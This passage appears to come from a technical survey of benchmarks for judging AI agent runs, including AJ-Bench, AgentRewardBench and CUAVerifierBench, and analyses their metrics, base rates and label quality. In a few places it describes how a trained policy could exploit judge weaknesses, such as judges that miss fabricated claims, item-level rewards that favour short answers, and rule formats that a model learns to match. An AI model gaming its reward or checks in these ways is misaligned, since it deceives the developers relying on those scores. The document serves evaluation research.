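The detailed specifications probably explain part of the contrast, since they leave less room for unjustified conditions. The scoring also matters, because Egashira and colleagues removed every test that failed on the correct program before counting how many faulty programs the suite caught. An agent writing a checker for a new task has no correct program to filter with, and a checker that requires every test to pass will reject a correct solution if one test is wrong. The best agent's tests were 96% valid. If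 invalid tests occur independently at that rate, a suite of 100 tests has about a 2% chance of accepting the correct program.

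## AJ-Bench: judging web search, data systems and office software

The programs in VerifierBench are fixed before any output arrives. A judge can instead inspect each finished attempt by opening the web pages an answer cites, querying the database an agent changed or clicking through the slides it edited. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test set for such judges. It compares judges that have tools to do this with judges that only read the trajectory, the record of what the agent did.

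### Seven components and three kinds of label

AJ-Bench has 155 tasks and 516 trajectories, divided very unevenly among seven components.

| Component | Tasks | Trajectories | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep search | 52 | 156 | People, using a rubric |
| Wide search | 9 | 27 | Vote of six models |
| Files | 24 | 129 | Scripts, checked by people |
| Postgres databases | 18 | 100 | Scripts, checked by people |
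| PowerPoint | 21 | 42 | Scripts, checked by people |
| Word | 12 | 24 | Scripts, checked by people |
| Excel | 19 | 38 | Scripts, checked by people |

The deep-search tasks come from *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of search agents. One task is to find three films that opened on the same day in 2024 in mainland China and the United States. Many answers are possible, so there is no reference answer. Annotators wrote a rubric for each response and labelled every criterion. GPT-4.1 split each response into items, such as one film with its date and sources, and the judge evaluates one item at a time.

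Wide-search tasks require a large table of facts. They come from *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for which people compiled a reference table for each question. Shi and colleagues labelled the items with the official WideSearch code and a majority vote of six models. Two of those models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also judges that AJ-Bench tests. WideSearch grades answers against the reference table, which the judges under test don't have, and this reduces the circularity. But if the voting models share a tendency, such as rejecting an unusual date format, the labels will reflect it.

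For the other five components, scripts check the final files or database. The office scripts compare the agent's file with a reference file and can miss valid alternatives, so people inspected every office trajectory. People also checked the labels for the file and database tasks.

A judge's scores on two components therefore differ partly because the labels differ. If 5% of the labels in a balanced component were wrong at random, a perfect judge would appear to have true positive and true negative rates of 95%, and a Youden's J of 0.90. To compare components fairly, an evaluator would have the same people relabel a random sample from each and estimate the share of wrong labels.

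### Removing questions about current facts and clues from length

Shi and colleagues dropped search questions about shopping and travel, where prices, ratings and links change quickly, and rewrote some other time-sensitive questions so that they no longer depended on the date. Otherwise, a judge that opened a page months after the annotators could see different facts, and its correct verdict would count as an error. As a result, AJ-Bench doesn't measure how well a judge checks current information, which *Mind2Web 2* found search agents struggle with. A developer who trains a policy on questions about current information would need a separate component for them.

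In the office tasks, successful runs usually take fewer steps, so a judge could do well by accepting short runs without looking at the document. To prevent this, Shi and colleagues picked successful runs with many steps and failed runs with few. An evaluator can check whether such a selection worked by scoring a rule that accepts every run below the median length. The rule's J should be close to zero.

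This selection makes the sample less typical of training. An agent that gives up early may leave obviously unfinished work, which is easier to reject than a long run with one small mistake at the end. The measured false positive rate could therefore understate the rate for a policy that mostly fails through small, late mistakes.

For the file and database tasks, Shi and colleagues kept up to three successful and three failed runs per task, from different models, and converted them to one format. This makes it harder for a judge to recognise a strong model by its style and accept whatever it wrote. They also excluded very hard tasks because these produced few successes.

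### F1 with and without tools

To limit costs, Shi and colleagues gave tools to only two models in the main comparison, GPT-5-mini at low reasoning effort and DeepSeek-V3.2. Both date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current judges can do. The table gives F1 in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Component | GPT-5-mini, no tools | GPT-5-mini, tools | Gain | DeepSeek-V3.2, no tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, tools | Gain |
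|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep search | 68.4 | 75.7 | 7.3 | 62.9 | 82.1 | 19.2 |
| Wide search | 60.8 | 65.9 | 5.1 | 63.7 | 72.5 | 8.8 |
| Files | 60.4 | 67.5 | 7.1 | 60.3 | 72.6 | 12.3 |
| Postgres | 65.5 | 67.3 | 1.8 | 66.3 | 72.7 | 6.4 |
| PowerPoint | 45.1 | 76.3 | 31.2 | 58.4 | 83.1 | 24.8 |
| Word | 48.4 | 72.2 | 23.8 | 69.8 | 78.6 | 8.9 |
| Excel | 64.4 | 81.9 | 17.5 | 70.1 | 79.7 | 9.6 |
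| Mean | 59.0 | 72.4 | 13.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 | 12.9 |

Both models gain about 13 points on average, but GPT-5-mini gains 2 points on Postgres and 31 on PowerPoint. The average weights each component equally, so the 24 Word trajectories count as much as the 156 deep-search ones.

The PowerPoint gain comes almost entirely from recall. With tools, GPT-5-mini accepted 71% of the successful runs, up from 33% without them, and 16% of the failed runs, up from 14%. A desktop trajectory consists largely of clicks at screen coordinates, which are hard to interpret without seeing the slide.

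The judges with tools also received different prompts from those without. For office tasks, judges without tools are instructed to look for "errors, inconsistencies, or failures in the execution". Judges with tools are instructed to focus on the main objective, accept other ways of reaching it, and check every relevant sheet or slide before rejecting a run. These instructions could raise recall on their own. Running the judge without tools under the second prompt, with the references to interaction removed, would separate the effect of the prompt from that of the tools.

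Giving a model tools sometimes lowered its F1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by about seven points on file tasks, to 62.7. GPT-5-mini's fell on wide search from 60.8 without tools to 51.1 when it used them through ReAct, which makes the model write out its reasoning before each action.

Some score differences on the small components come from very few runs. On Word, which has 12 successful and 12 failed runs, GPT-5-mini scored 72.0 at medium reasoning effort and 63.6 at high effort. These scores correspond to accepting 9 successful and 4 failed runs at medium effort, and 7 successful and 3 failed runs at high effort. At high effort, the model therefore judged two fewer successful runs correctly and one more failed run correctly.

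### What a judge that accepts everything scores

F1 needs a baseline, because a judge that never looks at the output can score well on it. Suppose that a share b of n outputs is correct, and the judge accepts c of them at random. It can expect bc true positives. Since F1 is twice the true positives divided by the number of correct outputs plus the number of accepted ones,

expected F1 = 2bc / (bn + c)

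This rises with c. An uninformative judge therefore does best by accepting all n outputs, as Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved. Setting c = n gives

F1 of accepting everything = 2b / (1 + b)

On balanced data this gives the same 0.667, while tossing a coin gives 0.5.

The table of task and trajectory counts in AJ-Bench doesn't give the class balance, but the published error rates determine it. Rearranging the rule for precision from the section on VerifyBench gives

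b / (1 − b) = precision / (1 − precision) × FPR / TPR

For each component, the results of both models, with and without tools, imply the same base rate once one recall figure is corrected. The recall printed for DeepSeek-V3.2 on Postgres contradicts its false negative rate, and only the false negative rate is consistent with the published F1.

| Component | Share correct | F1 of accepting everything | J, GPT-5-mini with tools | J, DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools |
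|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep search | 66% of items | 79.6 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Wide search | 47% of items | 64.1 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Files | 58 of 129 | 62.0 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Postgres | 47 of 100 | 63.9 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| PowerPoint | 21 of 42 | 66.7 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Word | 12 of 24 | 66.7 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Excel | 19 of 38 | 66.7 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

A judge that accepted everything would average 67.1 across the seven components. Nine of the 13 models that Shi and colleagues tested without tools score lower, including GPT-5 (61.0) and Claude Opus 4.5 (66.8).

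Those nine models can still be useful. GPT-5-mini with tools has an F1 of 75.7 on deep search, four points below the baseline, but its J of 0.35 shows that it separates correct from incorrect items moderately well. Its F1 is low because it rejects 28% of the correct items, and F1 doesn't count its correct rejections.

F1 can also be higher for the more lenient of two equally informative judges. On Postgres, DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools has an F1 5.4 points higher than GPT-5-mini, although their J values are almost the same. DeepSeek accepts 94% of the successful runs and 57% of the failed ones, compared with 71% and 35% for GPT-5-mini. A developer worried about rewarding failed runs might well prefer GPT-5-mini.

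### Deep-search scores near 81

On deep search, eight of the 13 models without tools have an F1 between 80.2 and 81.8, barely above the 79.6 a judge would get by accepting everything. Shi and colleagues publish no separate error rates for these eight, so readers can't tell how good they are. At this base rate, a judge could get an F1 of 81.3 by accepting every correct item and 90% of the incorrect ones (J = 0.10), or by accepting 68% of the correct items and none of the incorrect ones (J = 0.68).

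DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools has an F1 2.5 points above the baseline, and its error rates make it possible to test whether that difference is statistically significant. Assuming the items carry as much information as 156 independent ones, one per trajectory, the standard error of the difference is about three points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting a gap of this size would take over 800 independent items. Under the same assumption, the model's J of 0.47 has a standard error of 0.08 and is clearly above zero.

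The confidence intervals that Shi and colleagues report measure only how much the score varied over three runs on the same tasks. GPT-5-mini's interval for wide search without tools runs from 60.68 to 61.00, which shows how consistently it judged the same nine tasks but not how well it would judge others.

Making the incorrect items the positive class would help here, since they are the minority. DeepSeek's F1 would then be 65, compared with 51 for a judge that marks every item incorrect. Reporting both error rates is better still, because readers can use them and the base rate to calculate either version of F1.

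### From items to whole answers

Labeling each item separately produces many verdicts from few answers. One WideSearch question asks for every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, and its reference table has 533 rows. A judge can make dozens of mistakes by misreading one source that covers a whole tour.

The effective sample size shows how much this matters. If each trajectory has m items, and the judge's errors on two items from the same trajectory have a correlation of ρ, then N items are worth about

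N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose each of the 27 wide-search trajectories had 50 items, for 1,350 in total. With a correlation of 0.2, they would be worth about 125 independent items, and with a correlation of 1, only 27. Trajectories for the same task also share a question and often sources, so the true number could be closer to nine.

Shi and colleagues write that they combine the item verdicts within each search trajectory into a single result before calculating F1, but the published rates appear to be calculated from individual items. The base rate for wide search is 47.2%, which doesn't correspond to any whole number of the 27 trajectories. An evaluator should state whether the score is based on items or trajectories, and resample whole tasks when estimating its uncertainty.

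The unit matters even more when a training run rewards only complete answers. Suppose an answer has ten items and earns its reward only if the judge accepts all ten. DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools accepts 83% of correct deep-search items and 36% of incorrect ones. If its errors were independent, it would accept a fully correct answer about 15% of the time (0.83¹⁰) and an answer with one wrong item about 6% of the time. J would fall from 0.47 for single items to about 0.08 for these two kinds of answer. Correlated errors would change these figures, so the developer should also measure error rates on whole answers.

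Rewarding the share of correct items avoids this loss but ignores missing items, because the search prompts tell the judge to disregard completeness and check only the given item. An answer that lists only one of three correct films would still get a perfect score. Search agents also fail most often on completeness. Wong and colleagues found that item-level F1 could approach 80% with enough retries, while the best system got only 5% of the tables entirely right. A policy trained on item verdicts alone could learn to give short, safe answers, so the reward also has to count missing items.

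### Web pages change after labelling

Shi and colleagues can restore the files, databases and desktops by replaying the agent's actions, so every judge sees the same final state. The search judges instead open live web pages, which may have changed since the annotators read them or may not load during the test.

The judge is instructed to reject any claim it can't verify, so when a cited page disappears, it becomes more likely to reject a correct item, while it still rejects an incorrect one. For factual claims, the judge may search for another source, but if the rubric asks for a link, it has to assess the link it was given. If 5% of the correct items became impossible to verify, a recall of 83% would fall to 78%, although neither the judge nor the answers had changed. A model tested a year later would look worse for the same reason.

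Saving a copy of every page when the annotators label the answers would keep the evidence from changing. Some evaluators use the policy's own records instead. *VADE* (2026), which covers financial and legal research, has a judge check financial answers against a stored record of what the policy retrieved. On 60 answers, the judge and human reviewers agreed on 96.7% of the rulings on individual items. A stored record makes the check repeatable and exposes claims that the policy never looked up. But it contains only the pages the policy opened, so it may omit a better source that contradicts them.

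If an evaluator has to use live pages, all judges should run in the same period, and the log should record every page that failed to load. Relabelling a sample of the old items at the same time would show how many labels have gone out of date.

### Access to evidence doesn't guarantee a correct verdict

Most of the remaining errors in AJ-Bench come from misinterpreting evidence rather than failing to collect it. When Shi and colleagues classified DeepSeek-V3.2's errors on deep search, about 6% involved missing or wrong tool calls. In about 40% the judge misread what a tool returned, and in about 54% it drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. On file tasks, misreadings made up 56% of the errors.

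One of the file tasks asked the agent to rename a paper to `answer.html`. The judge searched for the file and correctly wrote that the agent had not created it, but the recorded verdict was a pass. Shi and colleagues suspect that the judge ran out of tokens or that the software extracted the wrong verdict. Such a case counts as a false positive even though the judge's reasoning was right.

Another task was to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder. The agent left one copy of each file in place. The judge considered both readings of the instruction and accepted the result, but the script requires every copy to be moved. The label follows the script, although a person could reasonably agree with the judge.

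Disagreements of this kind matter more as judges improve. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 2,586 human-labelled criteria from 100 runs of a personal assistant. Their judge, Sauron, disagreed with the labels on only 65 criteria, and 62 of those disagreements were about how to read the criterion. Labels from two more annotators could show how often people disagree about the same wording.

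Sanayei and colleagues treat failed criteria, about 30% of the total, as the positive class, so a judge that marked every criterion as failed would get an F1 of 0.46. The following judges all used GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Judge | Evidence besides the agent's response | F1 on ordinary runs | Detection rate minus false alarm rate on planted faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Final state and trajectory | 0.96 | 0.95 |
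| Gandalf | Final state | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Final state and trajectory | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Autorubric | None | 0.65 | −0.17 |

Agent-as-a-Judge could inspect everything Sauron could, but it scored little better on the ordinary runs than flagging every criterion. Gandalf did almost as well as Sauron on these runs without seeing the trajectory, and reached an F1 of 0.90 even on criteria about how the agent had worked. A judge can frequently infer the right verdict without the trajectory because some actions leave traces in the final state and an agent's own account of its work is often true.

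The last column comes from 637 pairs of runs in which only one version has a planted fault, such as a fabricated claim or an action that silently failed. Gandalf could barely tell the versions apart, but giving it the trajectory raised its score to 0.67. This weakness had not shown up in ordinary runs, and a policy could learn to exploit it. Sanayei and colleagues designed both Sauron and the faults, so the test may favour Sauron, but that doesn't explain why Gandalf improved so much when it saw the trajectory.

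Planted faults can also make a judge look better than it is. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets, tested its judge on 109 criteria, each with one clean example and one containing a deliberate, unambiguous violation. Over three runs, the judge accepted 3.4% of the violations and rejected 0.3% of the clean examples. In AJ-Bench, DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted 19% of the failed Excel runs and rejected 21% of the successful ones. The judges and tasks differ, but part of the gap is probably because the planted violations were unambiguous, while real agents also produce borderline work. A test set for office tasks needs both clear and borderline cases, with separate error rates for each.

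## Web agents: which score to report and whose labels to trust

Many web tasks have no script or reference answer that can determine whether an agent succeeded, so researchers ask people to label recorded runs. Two people often disagree about the same run, and a person may change a label after reading a checker's reasons, so a checker's measured error rates depend on who labelled the runs and what they had seen. Even with reliable labels, developers disagree about which score to use when choosing between two checkers.

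### AgentRewardBench: expert labels for 1,302 runs

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 runs by four agents on 351 tasks from five benchmarks. Six web-agent researchers labelled the runs using the screenshots and the agent's actions and stated reasoning. They recorded whether each run succeeded, whether it caused side effects and whether the agent repeated actions without making progress. They discussed doubtful runs until they agreed. A second person labelled only one agent's runs on one benchmark, WebArena, and agreed with the first label on success 89.3% of the time (a kappa of about 0.78).

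The test portion has 1,106 runs. The published recall figures imply that 295 succeeded and 811 failed, and the success rates listed for each agent give the same total. These counts give the last two columns of the next table. The official rules are the checking programs that come with the five benchmarks. The GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL judges read the agent's actions and reasoning and a text description of the final page. NNetNav is an older judge that rates a summary of the run.

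| Checker | Precision | Recall | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 3.9% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o judge | 69.8% | 83.1% | 13.1% | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-VL judge | 64.3% | 89.8% | 18.1% | 0.72 |
| NNetNav | 52.5% | 82.4% | 27.1% | 0.55 |

None of the 12 language-model judges reached a precision of 70%. All of them used models from 2025 or earlier, so this is weak evidence about current judges. The 30% of runs that Lù and colleagues describe as wrongly marked successful is a share of accepted runs, not all runs. The GPT-4o judge wrongly accepted 106 runs, about 10% of all runs. In one of its mistakes, the user had asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the cart, but the judge described this as a purchase.

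The GPT-4o judge's precision varies widely between benchmarks, but so does the share of successful runs.

| Benchmark | Successful / all runs | Precision | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena (office software) | 37 / 64 | 94.6% | 94.6% | 7.4% |
| AssistantBench (open web) | 8 / 108 | 77.8% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| WebArena (copies of common sites) | 119 / 310 | 70.2% | 89.1% | 23.6% |
| VisualWebArena (tasks with images) | 79 / 276 | 63.0% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
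| WorkArena++ (longer office tasks) | 52 / 348 | 63.0% | 55.8% | 5.7% |

The judge has the same precision on VisualWebArena and WorkArena++, but it accepts 20% of failed runs on the first and 6% on the second. Precision on WorkArena++ is low mainly because only 15% of the runs succeeded. If runs succeeded as often on WorkArena++ as on WorkArena, the same error rates would give a precision of 93%. A developer trying to reduce false acceptances should therefore start with WebArena and VisualWebArena, though precision alone would not show this.

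The judges did much worse on side effects. The experts found side effects in 72 of the 1,106 runs. The GPT-4o judge flagged 66 of these, but it flagged about three quarters of all runs, so its J was only about 0.15.

### Precision or balanced accuracy

Lù and colleagues chose precision as their main score because, in rejection fine-tuning, developers train a model on the runs that a checker accepts. A false positive adds a failed run to the training data, which does more harm than losing a good run to a false negative.

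This argument is strong when more runs are easy to collect. From the 1,106 test runs, the official rules would keep 165 successes and 32 failures, while the GPT-4o judge would keep 245 successes and 106 failures. By collecting about 50% more runs, a developer using the rules could also get 245 successes, but with only 48 failures. However, the successes that the rules reject aren't a random sample. On WebArena, for example, the rules rejected "The closest national park to Portland [...] is Acadia National Park" because they required the park's name alone. A model trained on the remaining runs would learn to give answers in the form the rules accept.

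Collot and colleagues argue for balanced accuracy because they want to use a judge instead to compare two models by the share of their outputs it flags. This comparison shrinks the true difference between the models by the factor J derived earlier, and balanced accuracy ranks judges in the same order as J.

The paper's main example compares two judges of safety violations on 1,000 outputs, 8.3% of which are violations. Violations are the positive class here, and the counts follow from the published rates.

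| Judge | Violations caught (of 83) | False alarms (of 917) | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63 | 133 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| B | 47 | 69 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.49 |

Precision, F1 and accuracy are higher for B, while balanced accuracy is higher for A, which Collot and colleagues call the better judge. A catches 16 more violations than B but raises 64 more false alarms, so it is better only if a missed violation is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. Accuracy weights the two errors equally. Balanced accuracy divides each error count by the size of its class, so one missed violation counts as much as 917/83, or about 11, false alarms. A team that has to review every alarm by hand might reasonably reject both weightings. Collot and colleagues concede that a judge with higher balanced accuracy can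 be worse for a particular use, and they recommend looking at both error rates as well.

Even for comparing models, J does not account for sampling noise. Judge A flags 19.6% of outputs and B flags 11.6%. A measured share y varies more between samples the closer it is to 50%, so A's share is noisier. The signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to J/√(y(1 − y)), which is 1.55 for A and 1.53 for B. A developer would therefore need almost the same number of outputs with either judge to detect a small difference between two models near this base rate.

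Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy ranked models best in 75% of cases, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. But they drew each judge's true and false positive rates at random between 0 and 1, so about half of the simulated judges were worse than chance. Balanced accuracy's advantage could be smaller among judges that a developer would seriously consider.

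The same comparison of errors applies to AgentRewardBench, where the GPT-4o judge accepts 80 more successful runs than the official rules do and 74 more failed ones. GPT-4o is the better choice if accepting a failed run is less than about 1.1 times as bad as rejecting a successful one. Balanced accuracy sets this ratio at 0.36, so it clearly favors GPT-4o. Precision ignores rejected successes, so a checker that accepted only one run, correctly, would get a perfect score. How much each error harms reinforcement learning is an empirical question, which the next section takes up. Until a developer has settled it, the most useful report gives both error rates and the number of runs in each class.

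Using J to compare models also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate for each model. AgentRewardBench gives some reason to doubt this. According to the experts, the GPT-4o agent succeeded on 42.3% of WebArena tasks and the Qwen2.5-VL agent on 33.3%. The GPT-4o judge put these rates at 50.0% and 52.6%, and the official rules put them at 25.6% and 29.5%, so both ranked the Qwen agent higher. With 78 runs per agent, either reversal could be due to chance. Reporting error rates separately for each agent would show whether the assumption holds.

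### CUAVerifierBench: a checker measured against people

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker called the Universal Verifier and a test set, CUAVerifierBench, to measure it. Each run has two labels. The outcome label records whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process label records how well the agent worked given the obstacles it met. An agent that finds the right product but can't buy it because the site demands a login has a failed outcome and a successful process. People score the process against a rubric, and a score of at least 0.8 counts as a success.

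The test set consists of runs by a small agent called Fara-7B. Microsoft's own annotators labelled 140 runs, and contractors hired through the company Browserbase labelled another 106, with two people per run. The contractors first judged each run without seeing the checker's verdict. They then read its verdict and scores and recorded whether they agreed.

Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with two older checkers. WebVoyager's judge reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer. WebJudge selects the most relevant screenshots and reads them along with the list of the agent's actions. The Universal Verifier writes a rubric from the task and finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. The table gives the results for outcome labels.

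| Runs | Checker | Accuracy | Kappa | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | WebVoyager (GPT-4o) | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| 140 | WebJudge (o4-mini) | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 140 | Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| 106 | WebVoyager (GPT-4o) | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| 106 | WebJudge (o4-mini) | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 106 | WebVoyager (GPT-5.2) | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
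| 106 | Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

The Universal Verifier accepts very few failed runs but rejects almost a third of the successful ones. The 106 runs are a better test of it than the 140 runs. Its developers measured its agreement with the labels on the 140 runs while revising it over 32 experiments, so those results are probably too favourable.

The published rates also reveal how many of those runs succeeded. Solving the formula for accuracy from the section on VerifyBench for the base rate gives

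π = (1 − accuracy − FPR) / (FNR − FPR)

For WebVoyager with GPT-4o, this gives a success share of (0.52 − 0.60)/(0.12 − 0.60) = 0.17, or about 18 of the 106 runs. The exact count is 17 successes and 89 failures, because the reported false negative rates of 0.12, 0.18 and 0.29 (the rate for WebJudge with GPT-5.2) are 2/17, 3/17 and 5/17 rounded. The same method gives 81 successes among the 140 runs.

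Because only 17 runs succeeded, each success that a checker wrongly rejects adds about six percentage points to its false negative rate. The Universal Verifier's rate of 31% has a standard error of about 11 points. A checker that rejected every run would be 84% accurate, only four points below the best checker.

Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier does better because of its design rather than a stronger model, since running WebVoyager on GPT-5.2 raised WebVoyager's kappa only modestly. On the 106 runs, this conclusion depends on the metric. WebVoyager's J rose from 0.28 to 0.54, most of the way to the Universal Verifier's 0.61. The gap in kappa is wider because successes are rare, which gives more weight to the extra failed runs that WebVoyager accepts.

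Agreement among the annotators is a rough guide to how well a checker could do. In the blind stage, two annotators agreed on the outcome of 79.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.57. On process, their kappa was between 0.36 and 0.45, depending on whether they gave a yes-or-no verdict or a score. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier, with a kappa of 0.58 on outcome and 0.43 on process, agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other.

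### Labels that people give after seeing the verdict

The main comparison on the 106 runs uses the outcome labels that annotators gave after reading the Universal Verifier's verdicts. An appendix compares the verdicts with the labels given both before and after annotators saw them. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Labels | Successes | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Recall | Kappa |
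|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 29 | 11 | 4 | 38% | 0.39 |
| After seeing the verdict | 17 | 11 | 4 | 65% | 0.63 |

The checker accepted 15 runs in both rows. Its recall and kappa rose because the labels on 12 runs it had rejected changed from success to failure. The kappa of 0.58 in the main comparison is an average over three runs of the checker. Individual annotators changed 34 outcome judgments, and 33 of the new judgments matched the checker's verdict.

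The claim that the checker agrees with people as well as they agree with each other therefore rests on labels that its verdicts influenced. When nobody had seen its verdict, its kappa with the human labels was 0.39, compared with 0.57 between two annotators. Even this comparison favors the checker, since a label that combines several people's judgments should be easier to agree with than one person's.

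The later labels may still be closer to the truth, because long runs contain many details and a thorough checker can find mistakes that people miss. One task, for example, was to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set the right filters, and an annotator accepted its answer. The checker flagged a cheaper car visible in the results, and the annotator agreed.

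All the corrections came from one of the checkers being compared, the Universal Verifier. If WebVoyager or WebJudge had detected something that both the annotators and the Universal Verifier missed, nobody would have changed the label. This could affect the ranking. If the 12 changes were the only ones and WebVoyager with GPT-5.2 accepted at least 4 of those 12 runs, it has a higher J than the Universal Verifier on the blind labels. If it accepted at least 6, it also has a higher kappa. It accepted 28% of all the runs finally labelled as failures. At that rate it would have accepted 3 or 4 of the 12, and perhaps more, because these runs had looked successful to people.

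An evaluator can avoid this bias and still give annotators a second look by showing them the objections of all the checkers together, without the checkers' names. Pooling counterexamples solves the same problem for judges of code. The report should still include the blind labels, because only they measure how often people and a checker agree independently.

How an evaluator combines two people's labels also matters. The agreement figures imply that each annotator called about 39% of the runs successful in the blind stage, and that both did so for about 29 runs. That is also the number of successes in the combined labels, so nearly every disputed run was labelled a failure, although Rosset and colleagues say a third vote broke ties. Treating disputed runs as failures favours a strict checker. After the annotators read the verdicts, they agreed on more runs, but kappa between them fell from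 0.57 to 0.53 because, with fewer successes, more of their agreement could have come about by chance.

### Checking the labels again

Rosset and colleagues also had one annotator re-examine 30 AgentRewardBench runs that the experts had labelled successful and that had ended within the step limit. The annotator judged 8 of them to be failures. In one of these, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot.

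They call 8/30, or 27%, a false positive rate, but it is the share of labelled successes that are wrong, or one minus the precision of the labels. A false positive rate is the share of failed runs that are labelled successful, and this sample contains no runs that the experts had labelled as failures. Among all runs that ended within the limit, the experts labelled 312 successful and 283 failed. If 27% of the labelled successes are wrong and the labelled failures are all right, there are 83 mistaken labels and 366 real failures, so the false positive rate is 83/366, or 23%. Over all 1,302 runs it would be about 8%, because most of the runs that hit the limit were clear failures.

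With 30 runs, the 95% interval for the 27% is 14% to 44%. The annotator may also have applied stricter guidelines than the original experts, so some of the eight could reflect different standards rather than mistakes. Even so, if a quarter of the labelled successes fail the stricter standard, a checker that applied it perfectly would have a recall of about 75% on the original labels and would look too strict.

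In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the opposite mistake, successful runs scored as failures. They sampled 150 runs that the official checkers of five benchmarks had scored as failures, 93 of them from AgentRewardBench's collection. They used models to decide where to focus human labelling.

1. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model labelled all 150 runs without seeing each other's answers. They could call a run a real failure, a success that the checker had missed, a broken task or unclear, and they also classified the cause of each real failure.
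2. Two groups of people reviewed all 74 runs on which the models disagreed, along with 30 randomly chosen runs on which they agreed. Neither group saw the other's labels or the models'.
3. The people's shared verdict settled each reviewed run, and a majority vote settled disagreements. The other 46 runs kept the label on which the models had agreed.

The 30 random runs matter because people who reviewed only disagreements could not detect a mistake that both models shared.

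Dong and colleagues found that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong (95% interval, 10.4% to 22.0%). Of these, 16 were for runs in which the agent had succeeded, and 7 were for runs in which the task was broken, for instance because a search engine blocked the agent. The results agree well with the expert labels in AgentRewardBench on WebArena and VisualWebArena. On the other two benchmarks, the samples contain too few missed successes to draw much of a conclusion.

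| Runs the official rules rejected | Successes among them, Lù and colleagues | Successes among them, Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 55 of 229 (24%) | 5 of 23 (22%) |
| VisualWebArena | 33 of 222 (15%) | 3 of 23 (13%) |
| WorkArena | 3 of 30 (10%) | 0 of 24 |
| AssistantBench | 7 of 104 (7%) | 0 of 23 |

These figures, like those in *TinyV*'s audit of mathematics answers, are shares of rejections, not false negative rates. The WebArena rules miss 55 of 119 successes, a false negative rate of 46%.

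The overall figure depends on the labeller. On the 104 runs that all four labelled, Claude's labels contradicted 7.7% of the verdicts, GPT-5.5's contradicted 13.5%, and those of the two human groups contradicted 13.5% and 20.2%. Kappa was 0.59 between the two human groups, but only 0.19 to 0.32 between the human groups and the models. These runs include every case on which the models disagreed, so agreement on ordinary runs should be higher. Labellers also need screenshots. Without them, GPT-5.5 found 8 missed successes instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10.

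Some disagreements come from different definitions of success, and adding labellers won't resolve those. Dong and colleagues count a failure verdict as wrong if a blocked website made the task impossible. The same verdict is right under CUAVerifierBench's outcome label because the user didn't get what they asked for. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a third standard, which fails a correct answer if the agent didn't obtain or check it through the environment. A checker's instructions should therefore define success the same way as the annotators' instructions.

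OSReward also keeps the runs that annotators disagree about. Three people labelled each of its 1,019 runs, and two senior reviewers discussed every disagreement and gave a final label. Most of the 284 runs in its hard subset come from these disagreements. On that subset, the best of 27 judges scored below 70% accuracy, and the average was 52%. Keeping these runs makes the test more realistic, but some of the judges' errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous run. If a second pair of reviewers labelled the subset, their agreement with the first pair would show how high a judge could realistically score.

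### Checkers that may abstain

People can mark a run as unclear, but most checkers have to accept or reject it. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a checker that can also abstain. The checker inspects the screen, files and databases the agent left behind. It accepts a run when it has direct evidence for every requirement, rejects it when two separate checks refute the same requirement, and otherwise abstains.

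On 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, the agent succeeded 160 times according to the official checker. VeriCUA gave a verdict on 78% of the runs and was right on 88.7% of those. These figures imply about 79 abstentions, 42 on successful runs and 37 on failed ones. The results depend heavily on how an evaluator counts the abstentions.

| Treatment of abstentions | Recall | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
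| Count as rejections | 71% | 14% | 0.57 |
| Leave out | 97% | 17% | 0.80 |
| Count as errors | 71% | 32% | 0.39 |

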